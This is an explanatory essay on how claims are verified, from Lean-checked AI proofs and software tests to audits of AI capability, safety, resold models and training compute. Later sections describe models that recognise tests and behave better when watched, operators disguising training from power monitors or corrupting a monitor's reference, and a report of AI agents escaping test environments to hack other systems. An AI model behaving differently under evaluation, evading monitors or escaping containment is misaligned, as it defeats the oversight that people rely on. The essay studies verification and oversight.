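Running the check takes much less time. Con-leche rechecks Lean's main library of 2.5 million lines in about 100 seconds. If it kept that pace, it would check the 43.1 million lines of the classification in about half an hour. Memory can be a bigger obstacle. The mathematician who examined the Fermat proof for Anthropic ran out of it on an ordinary machine and had to borrow one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

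AI has therefore made checking easier mainly by reducing the work of translating proofs into Lean, and the person making the claim can do that work. A journal or prize committee can now reasonably ask an AI company for a Lean proof instead of finding experts to read hundreds of pages.

### Whether the theorem is the right one

Lean can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem:

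$$\text{for all natural numbers } a,b,c,n \text{ with } n\ge 3,\quad a^n+b^n\ne c^n.$$

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so $a=b=c=0$ is a counterexample and the statement is false. Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon discover the mistake. A statement that is too weak is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it. For example, an AI system called Aristotle solved a version of Paul Erdős's problem 124 that was weaker than Erdős had intended. According to *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), nobody had noticed the error until Aristotle found a trivial proof.

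The Lean code may also prove something other than the paper's main result. By mid-November OpenAI had released 290 theorems with Lean code, and for around 38 of them the code didn't state the main theorem, though OpenAI had not claimed that it did. For a paper on Lech's conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, the code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. A reader therefore has to open the file to find out whether Lean has checked the main theorem.

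Two proofs can support the same correct headline but establish theorems of different strength. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI both released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that Anthropic's proof gives a larger minimum size for the circuits needed to compute a certain function of an $n \times n$ matrix. The exponent in this bound is proportional to $\log^{4/3} n$ in Anthropic's result and $\log^{5/4} n$ in OpenAI's.

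Even careful people often make mistakes when they write formal statements of theorems. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 statements that people wrote and reviewed by hand. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them (22%), which the team corrected before publication. In seven other cases, the original paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem is false.

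An AI review isn't enough by itself either. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested translations of 227 textbook statements, and its partly automated review missed about one in six of the errors that people had confirmed. The people had themselves accepted at least three bad translations. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project on economics papers, found that its most common problem was a mismatch between the paper's statement and the Lean translation. The project has an AI system translate the Lean statement back into ordinary notation without seeing the paper, so that a person can compare the result with the original.

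The most prominent case is OpenAI's proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined. Five experts led by the physicist David Gross reviewed it. Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, write that a computer can settle whether the formal proof is valid, but that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". In an earlier update, Douglas and colleagues had described their main task as comparing the proof's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. OpenAI's first statement of the theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory it constructed was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

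Reading the definitions is far less work than reading the proof, but it can still be a lot. The statement of the classification theorem depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions, or one line in every 7,700 of the whole project. When the Xena post appeared in November, its author had yet to meet anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups, and thought the best evidence for the statement was that Axiom had managed to prove it. If a faulty definition left a real group off the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would fail, so a successful proof is good evidence against mistakes of that kind. But a definition that was too broad would make the theorem easier to prove, so a successful proof is no evidence against that kind of mistake.

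### The written proof and its sources

Most AI-written proofs also come as an ordinary paper, and the Lean code doesn't guarantee that the paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show this with a school-level example in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*. They asked a chatbot to translate into Lean a wrong proof of a true claim, that $x^3-x^2-x+1$ is never negative when $x\ge -1$. The proof factored the polynomial as $(x-1)(x+1)^2$. The chatbot instead used the correct factors, $(x-1)^2(x+1)$, and Lean accepted the result. Someone who saw only that the "translation" had passed would have believed the wrong proof.

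Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the paper and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that fluid flows obeying the Navier–Stokes equations can break down in finite time. For example, one estimate in the paper needs information about four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version needs five. They don't say the paper is wrong, and they accept that Lean has established the theorem. The difference matters to mathematicians who want to learn the method or reuse an intermediate result, because they would need to cite the version Lean checked.

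They also prove that, in general, translating mathematical prose faithfully is harder than the halting problem, which no program can solve in every case. That rules out software that always succeeds, but not software that succeeds on most papers.

Translation can also make a proof checker reject good work. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates proofs from ordinary language into Lean and looks for mistakes. The system rarely accepted a wrong or incomplete proof, but it rejected 15 of 56 fully correct proofs (27%), marking 11 as containing an error and 4 as incomplete. Lean's kernel almost never wrongly accepts or rejects a proof, so most of these rejections presumably came from the translation.

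Lean cannot check whose ideas a proof uses. The Yang–Mills committee found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind its construction, and Moshkovitz complained that the citations in the Unique Games paper were often irrelevant and confusing. Only someone who knows the field can easily spot such problems. In First Proof Project's *Third Batch* (2026), a test of AI systems on unpublished research problems, roughly 30 expert referees had a week to review five systems' solutions to ten problems. They scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. A Lean proof could have saved much of their work on correctness, but little of their work on exposition and attribution.

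### Code that passes its tests

Developers of ordinary software rarely write down exactly what a program should do in every case, so there is usually no statement to prove. They write tests instead. Each test gives the program an input and compares the output with the right answer. A failed test reveals a fault in the program or the test, but a passed test shows only that the program handled one input correctly.

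Suppose that an AI-written program gives the wrong answer on a fraction $f$ of inputs, and that a developer tries $n$ inputs at random. The program passes all the tests with probability

$$(1-f)^n.$$

A program that is wrong 1% of the time has a 37% chance of passing 100 tests. The developer needs about 300 tests to have a 95% chance of catching the fault, and about 3 million if the program fails on one input in a million. A fault that rare may never affect ordinary users, but an attacker can search for an input that triggers it.

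The Lean kernel worked well for years but still had faults. According to Breitner, people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through until AI models became good at looking for them in 2026. Millions of lines of mathematics had gone through the kernel by then, but nearly all of them were honest proofs, which tested its false reject rate (how often it rejects valid proofs) thoroughly but its false accept rate (how often it accepts invalid ones) poorly.

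Tests are weaker still if the AI system that wrote the program also wrote the tests, since it may have misunderstood the task in the same way both times. Developers can reduce this risk by writing the tests themselves, or by hiding some of them from the AI system so that it can't write code just to pass them.

For critical software, developers can prove that a program is correct, as with con-leche. The proof covers con-leche's method but not the compiler that turns its code into machine instructions, which may have bugs. De Moura recommends also running a second version written in another language, because the same compiler bug is unlikely to affect both. A proof also needs an exact description of what the program should do, which was possible to write for con-leche but would be hard to write for a shopping website.

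### Experiments that somebody has to repeat

Suppose an AI system reports that 55% of patients who received a treatment improved, compared with 50% of those who didn't. A reviewer can rerun the calculation in seconds, but invented data would pass that check, as journals have found.

The reviewer needs new patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about 1,560 people in each group:

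$$\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(0.55\times 0.45+0.5\times 0.5)}{(0.55-0.5)^2}\approx 1{,}560.$$

A second team needs as many people as the first, so checking the result takes as much work as producing it honestly. If the AI system made the result up, checking it takes far more work than inventing it did. Even a failed replication leaves some doubt, because a study of this size misses a real effect one time in five.

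Experiments run entirely on a computer are easier to check, since another team can rerun the program with new random inputs. For other experiments, scientists have to choose which results to repeat. The obvious candidates are those that other people plan to build on or that would change how doctors treat patients.

### Answers to factual questions

A chatbot's factual answers are usually easy to check, but they may need checking often. If 14% of its answers about how and where to vote are wrong or outdated, and the errors are independent, a voter who relies on five of them has a 47% chance that all five are right.

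A voter can check a polling station's opening hours with the local election office, which is the equivalent of the issuer. But a voter who does that has found the answer without the chatbot's help. If the chatbot links to the right official page, the voter doesn't have to search for it and can check the answer by reading a few lines.

Unlike a valid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, facts like these also go out of date. A correct answer about where a polling station is becomes wrong if officials move it.

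### When checking is easier than producing

People often say that checking an answer is easier than finding it. For AI to save work, however, checking has to be easier by enough to make up for the wrong answers. Suppose that doing a task by hand costs $P$, and an AI system's attempt costs $a$ and is right with probability $p$. Somebody checks the attempt at a cost of $V$, never makes a mistake in checking, and does the task by hand if the attempt is wrong. On average this costs $a+V+(1-p)P$, which is less than $P$ only if

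$$V < pP-a.$$

If an AI system's attempt takes almost no effort, using it and checking the result saves effort only when the check takes less than a share $p$ of the effort of doing the work directly, where $p$ is the probability that the system is right. For a system that is right 86% of the time, a check that takes half as much effort as the work reduces the total by 36%, but one that takes 90% as much wastes effort. Checking a polling station's location takes about as much effort as finding it in the first place, so a chatbot would have to be almost perfect for asking and then checking to be worthwhile.

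With a proof checker, $V$ can be so small that an unreliable AI system is still useful. A mathematician can let it fail a thousand times and look only at the attempt that Lean accepts, provided the formal statement is right. The calculation also assumes that the person who runs the AI system checks its output, which isn't true when people send bug reports or manuscripts to strangers.

Some claims are hard to check no matter who pays for the checking. Anyone can confirm that a delivery route through 50 towns is shorter than 1,000 kilometres by adding up the distances. Confirming that no shorter route exists can be far more difficult, and nobody knows a method that is quick in every case. One script can prove that a program has a fault, but no number of passed tests can prove that it has none. A developer's claim that an AI system will never do something dangerous is also a claim that something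 doesn't exist. One example of the system doing it would refute the claim, but a few good demonstrations can't establish it.

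## Checking claims about AI systems

Companies make claims about their AI systems that no proof checker can verify. A developer may say that a model outperforms its rivals, that it rarely misbehaves, or that training it took less computation than a legal threshold. A firm that sells access to models may say which one its customers are getting. The company making the claim usually holds most of the evidence.

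| Claim | Who makes it | Who could check it | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| How capable a model is | Developer | Outside evaluators, rivals, customers | The model itself, with good tools and settings |
| How safely it behaves | Developer | Evaluators, regulators | The model, plus records of how it behaves in real use |
| Which model customers get | Seller of access | Customers, the original developer | The answers, plus a genuine copy to compare them with |
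| How much computing training took | Developer | Auditors, inspectors | Training logs, plus physical measurements |

### How capable a model is

Developers usually report capability as a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with known answers. Anyone who can use the model can run the same tasks, but their score may differ depending on the instructions, software tools and computing they give the model. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* calls the work of getting the best performance from a model "elicitation" and makes separate forecasts for low and high levels of it. A developer has more time and more reason than an outsider to find the best settings. A lower outside score is therefore weak evidence that the developer exaggerated, and it may understate what the model can do.

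Comparisons between companies have the same weakness. In December 2026 Anthropic published scores on its internal capability index, which combines many benchmarks. Its best released model, Fable 5.2, scored 179.4, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one, so some of the three-point gap may come from that difference. Anthropic adapted the index from a public one by the research group Epoch AI. A set of notes titled *Epoch AI* explains that the internal version relies mostly on Anthropic's own benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones.

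Test questions can also leak into the text that a model learns from. A model that can solve 60% of a test, but has memorised the answers to a random 20% of it, will score 68%. Errors in MMLU, a multiple-choice test from 2020, provide a partial check for leaks. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, according to the newsletter Understanding AI, so a model that answered every sound question correctly would score about 93%. To score 97%, it would also have to match more than half of the faulty answers, most likely because it had seen the answer key. GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, which is below the 93% ceiling but doesn't rule out a leak. AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores. Evaluators can avoid leaks by writing new questions, as the First Proof Project did with unpublished research problems.

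Developers normally want their models to look capable, but a limit on capability would give them a reason to make those models look weak. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) replied for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure misses what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902), but o3 scores 149 on Anthropic's index and GPT-4.5 scores 137, so a limit on loss could have stopped GPT-4.5 while allowing the stronger o3. The two companies also measure loss on different data, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) points out, so the same number could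 not serve as a limit for both.

Kaplan adds that a developer could make its loss look worse at almost no cost, because customers don't pay for low loss. To look weak on a broad index of abilities, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie to auditors. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) agree in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that developers could game a limit on loss, but would still accept one alongside other measures.

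Outsiders have the least access to the strongest models. An unreleased Anthropic model from November scored 186.3 on the company's index, nearly seven points above Fable 5.2. Evaluators can test such a model only if the company lets them in. Anthropic did let in METR, a nonprofit that studies AI risks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, so readers know where the gaps are but have to trust METR about much of the evidence.

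### How safely a model behaves

A developer may claim that a model cannot help with something dangerous. To test this, evaluators can ask novices to work through a simulated part of a biological attack, some with the model and some without, and measure how much the model helps. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes such studies and the safety frameworks that some developers have published. A framework sets out in advance which abilities would pose an intolerable risk without sufficient safeguards. Each developer writes its own framework, so an outside evaluator can only check whether a model has reached a threshold that the developer chose.

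A claim that a model could do harm but doesn't is harder to check. Kaplan published misbehaviour scores (lower is better) from an automated audit of four Claude models that had gone through the second stage of training together.

| Model | Misbehaviour score |
|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 3.19 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 3.10 |
| Opus 5.5 | 2.79 |
| Fable 5.2 | 2.67 |

The largest model, Fable 5.2, did best. But it also scored highest on test awareness, a measure of how far a model recognises that it is being tested, so Kaplan calls the evidence preliminary. The published scores don't show whether Fable 5.2 behaves better than the others in general or only when it notices a test.

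Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in those. Evaluators will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of their tests. Running more tests of the same kind won't correct the estimate, because the tests aren't a fair sample of what the model does in use.

Records of real use would be better evidence, but the developer holds them. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to give evaluators from several outside organisations access to systems and data comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents. OpenAI has made a similar commitment, according to 机器之心. How much the public learns will depend partly on what the companies can redact, as it did with METR's assessment.

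### Which model customers are getting

Many people use AI models through a company that resells access, and they see only the answers. The reseller can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied unofficial resellers, which have many customers in places where the developers don't sell access. They found 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three services. Their fingerprinting program sent each model a set of questions and compared the answers with those of known models.

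Eleven of the 24 combinations of model and service failed. At two services, for example, the model sold as GPT-5 answered more like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller open model.

In a controlled trial, the fingerprinting program wrongly failed 3% of genuine models and passed 5% of substitutes. If all 24 had been genuine, it should have failed about one, not 11. However, the trial covered only six set-ups, and four of the 11 failures matched a larger or newer model than the one advertised. A reseller has little to gain by serving GPT-5 to somebody who paid for GPT-5-mini, so some of these cases may be errors or careless routing. Zhang and colleagues say that a match is evidence of substitution but doesn't prove it or show what the seller intended.

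Passing the check was not very reassuring either. The program correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, but the model answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly through them, compared with 84% through Google's official service. The audit could not establish why. Safety research is also affected. On one test of whether attackers can draw harmful answers from the same model, the official version scored 0.90 for harmfulness and the resold ones about 0.67, so a researcher who used a reseller would have underestimated the risk.

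A compressed copy of the right model is harder to detect than a different model. Sellers can cut costs by quantising a model, or storing its numbers less precisely. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained programs to distinguish text by quantised models from text by the originals. The programs were right about half the time, no better than guessing, although the same method had distinguished different models with about 98% accuracy in earlier work. Asking the models didn't help, since they could seldom report their own size or precision correctly.

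TokenRhythm Technologies' *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a more sensitive audit for catching sellers who use a different model for only some of the answers. The auditor runs a genuine copy of the advertised model and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Honest sellers use different settings, which tend to make all their answers more surprising or all of them less so. The audit adjusts for that shift and counts the answers that still look out of place.

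The company tried the audit on 26 honest sellers and on mixtures in which a substitute wrote one answer in ten. With 200 requests, it caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and 99% of the time in the median setting. It wrongly flagged each honest seller in at most 6.9% of audits. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in fees and took a few minutes of computing. In the tests with short answers, an adapted version of the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) never caught the substitution at the same one-in-ten rate.

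The new audit did badly in one case, an older version of the Qwen model served from its developer's own platform. In the tests with longer answers, it caught this model 0% of the time when the model wrote one answer in ten and 7% of the time when it wrote one in four. When another provider served the same model, the audit caught it 69% and 98% of the time. In the tests with short answers, it caught the version from the developer's platform 42% and 78% of the time. Whether the audit catches a substitute therefore depends on the kind of request and how the seller runs the substitute, as well as which model it is.

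Auditors can use this method only on models they can download and run. For a closed model such as Claude, they must either get the developer's help or compare the reseller's answers with those from the official service, as Zhang and colleagues did.

Secure hardware could remove the need to judge the answers. The seller runs the model in a protected part of the chip, which signs a statement of which program and model it has loaded. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced the number of words served per second by less than 3% when 64 requests arrived at once, though the first word took 16% longer to appear. Customers would have to trust the chip's maker instead of the seller. Sellers would also have to offer the service, and those most likely to cheat have the least reason to offer it.

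### How much computing went into training

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply special safety duties to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ arithmetic operations. Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons, so outsiders estimate it from prices, chip purchases and guesses about a model's size.

Anthropic co-founder Kaplan wrote in December 2026 that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models have typically been too high. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than $10^{26}$ operations. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, said some took considerably less.

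*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong, shows how uncertain the outside estimates were. One commenter had guessed that training the Opus 4 models took $3\times10^{26}$ operations. After Anthropic's statement, the commenter cut the estimated hardware from the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips to 25,000, which meant changing assumptions about the chips' precision, how fully Anthropic used them and how much text the models had learned from. The commenter also noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed the threshold.

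A company's total spending doesn't show how much it spent on a particular training run. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, a training run of $10^{26}$ operations would take about 70 million chip-hours and cost $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. The rest pays for experiments, other training runs and customers' use.

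Anthropic's figures warrant some caution because they support its argument that regulators should look beyond computing. But McCandlish said that publishing them hurt the company competitively. Since June, Anthropic has also recommended lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$, which he expects would affect it more than most other developers. That makes the statement more credible, although confirming it would still require an auditor with access to the training logs and a way to check them.

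### Proposals for verifying agreements

Companies or countries that agreed to limit AI development would want to know whether the others were complying. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. Inspectors must confirm that declared computing was what its owner says it was, and that nobody is using large amounts of undeclared computing.

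Under most proposals, the owner of a data centre declares what its chips are doing, and inspectors then check. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight sets of proposals. Seven include inspectors on site, and four include measuring devices outside the chips.

Inspectors can test a declaration by rerunning parts of the declared work, as the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) provides. If 5% of the segments of a training run were false, rerunning 60 random segments would have a 95% chance of including at least one false segment. However, inspectors can't require identical results. When Cai and colleagues turned off the randomness in a model's answers, different services still never produced exactly the same text as the researchers' own copy of the model. Inspectors would have to tolerate small differences without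 leaving room for cheating. Baker and colleagues list testing for forged training records as an unsolved problem.

Records of what computing was used for are easier to falsify. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log all its work, publish the share of its computing that goes to making models more capable, and let an independent auditor verify the figures. In their example of a slowdown, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, and estimate that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 20% might be using 26%.

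Auditors would also need to agree on what counts as “capabilities activities”. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, favour a definition that errs towards including too much, because companies would have a reason to relabel their work to keep it from being counted.

Chips are easier to track than what they are used for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that fewer than 20 facilities make the most advanced chips, so a registry could follow each new one from the factory to its data centre. Inspectors could then count the chips there. Chips already sold are harder to find. If inspectors couldn't establish what a group of chips was doing, the draft treaty would require their owner to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

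| Evidence | Physical fact behind it | How it can mislead | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Register of new chips | Few factories can make them | It may miss older chips or new suppliers | Proposal |
| Power measurements | Computing uses electricity | Other work can look like training | Tests on one chip and in simulation |
| Recorded network traffic | Chips in a large training run exchange data | The recording device may be insecure | Schematic design |
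| Rerun training segments | The declared code and data must give the declared result | It doesn't cover undeclared chips | Proposal with unsolved problems |
| Logs of purpose | None | The company writes the labels | Proposal |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a design for a network traffic recorder that both sides could trust.

Evaluators inside the companies could check promises that leave little physical trace. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic said it would delay the first stage of training for its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company delayed the training or never planned to start it sooner. An evaluator who could read the company's plans and see its training jobs would have a much better chance.

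### What power measurements can detect

Training a large model makes many chips calculate together and then pause to exchange results, about once a second, so the power they draw rises and falls in the same rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested whether a meter on the supply to a whole data centre could detect this pattern. In simulations, the paper's program detected at least 96% of training runs whose operators did not try to hide them, with a false alarm rate of 1%.

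They then tried eight ways of hiding the rhythm. The most effective one hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations. But over a whole day, the program caught at least 87% of such runs, with a false alarm rate of 0.1% per run. A long training run gives the checker many samples from one source, which helps just as it does with a suspected bot's posts. In small experiments, an operator using this disguise also needed 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model.

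These results come from simulated power data, and other workloads with a similar rhythm can cause false alarms. The method looks for chips working in step, so it may not apply to training in which they don't.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current of a real chip while it did only permitted work, then trained software to flag anything that looked different. When the operator hid training among permitted work, the software detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That is a good result for one chip, but at the same rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. Inspectors would need to combine the signals or measure the whole building.

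The monitor relies on a trusted reference, which can be corrupted. In one test, recordings of training made up about 5% of those used to set the alarm threshold. In one of the runs, the monitor then missed all the hidden training and raised no extra alarms to signal a problem. The remedy, as with morphed passport photos, is to supervise how the reference is made.

### Secrecy, cost and evasion

Companies fear that inspectors will leak their methods, and countries fear espionage. Baker and colleagues reply that inspectors could analyse sensitive data on secured computers that reveal only whether the rules have been followed. A power meter also reveals much less than a copy of the code. But secrecy prevents the public from evaluating the evidence, as METR's redacted assessment shows. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate information and power, and suggest confining it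 to very large computing projects and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement.

Methods of checking claims about AI systems vary widely in cost. Designers could add power meters to existing data centres, but some of the stronger schemes need redesigned hardware or separate computers that both sides trust. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Baker and colleagues recommend combining six types of check, three technical and three based on people. If each check independently had a 50% chance of catching a violation, a cheat would escape all six less than 2% of the time. But the checks are unlikely to be independent, because a government that can intimidate whistleblowers can probably also coach the people inspectors interview.

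The most serious objection is that some computing may go undeclared. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes how a country might do forbidden research on a small secret cluster and use the results in permitted training on its monitored chips. Reviewing the code and data for that training could reveal the new methods, but only if inspectors recognised them.

Better algorithms also make secret clusters more useful. At the chip speed assumed earlier, a run of $10^{26}$ operations needs about 32,000 chips for 90 days, and a run of $10^{25}$ needs about 3,200. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN called Anthropic's figures bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing, and another commenter concluded that covert projects would be easier than one such proposal assumes. The commenter who had revised the Opus estimate replied that the answer depends on how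 much computing dangerous abilities require, and guessed that a model like the first Fable 5 would still need about $10^{26}$ operations with the latest methods. If so, monitoring large clusters still delays secret projects, but each improvement in efficiency shortens the delay.

### Legal powers in late 2026

The European Commission has broader formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers, as The Next Web reported that month. It can request access to a model, including its source code, under the AI Act. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training took more than $10^{25}$ operations, the lower threshold that Anthropic now recommends in the United States.

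It is less clear how far these powers reach into a company's own research. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, after AI agents from both companies got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Next Web reported that some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers such testing. That could exempt some of the strongest models, which companies use internally before releasing them or without ever releasing them.

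In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement. But the same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which were available again from 1 July. An analysis in Lawfare that October called the result a licensing system in practice. The government can therefore put strong pressure on a developer, but it doesn't have a routine right to inspect the developer's logs or data centres.

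State safety duties depend on the $10^{26}$ threshold for training compute, so a developer's own compute figure may determine whether the duties apply. McCandlish said the rules had already failed to cover an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, because they relied on that threshold alone.
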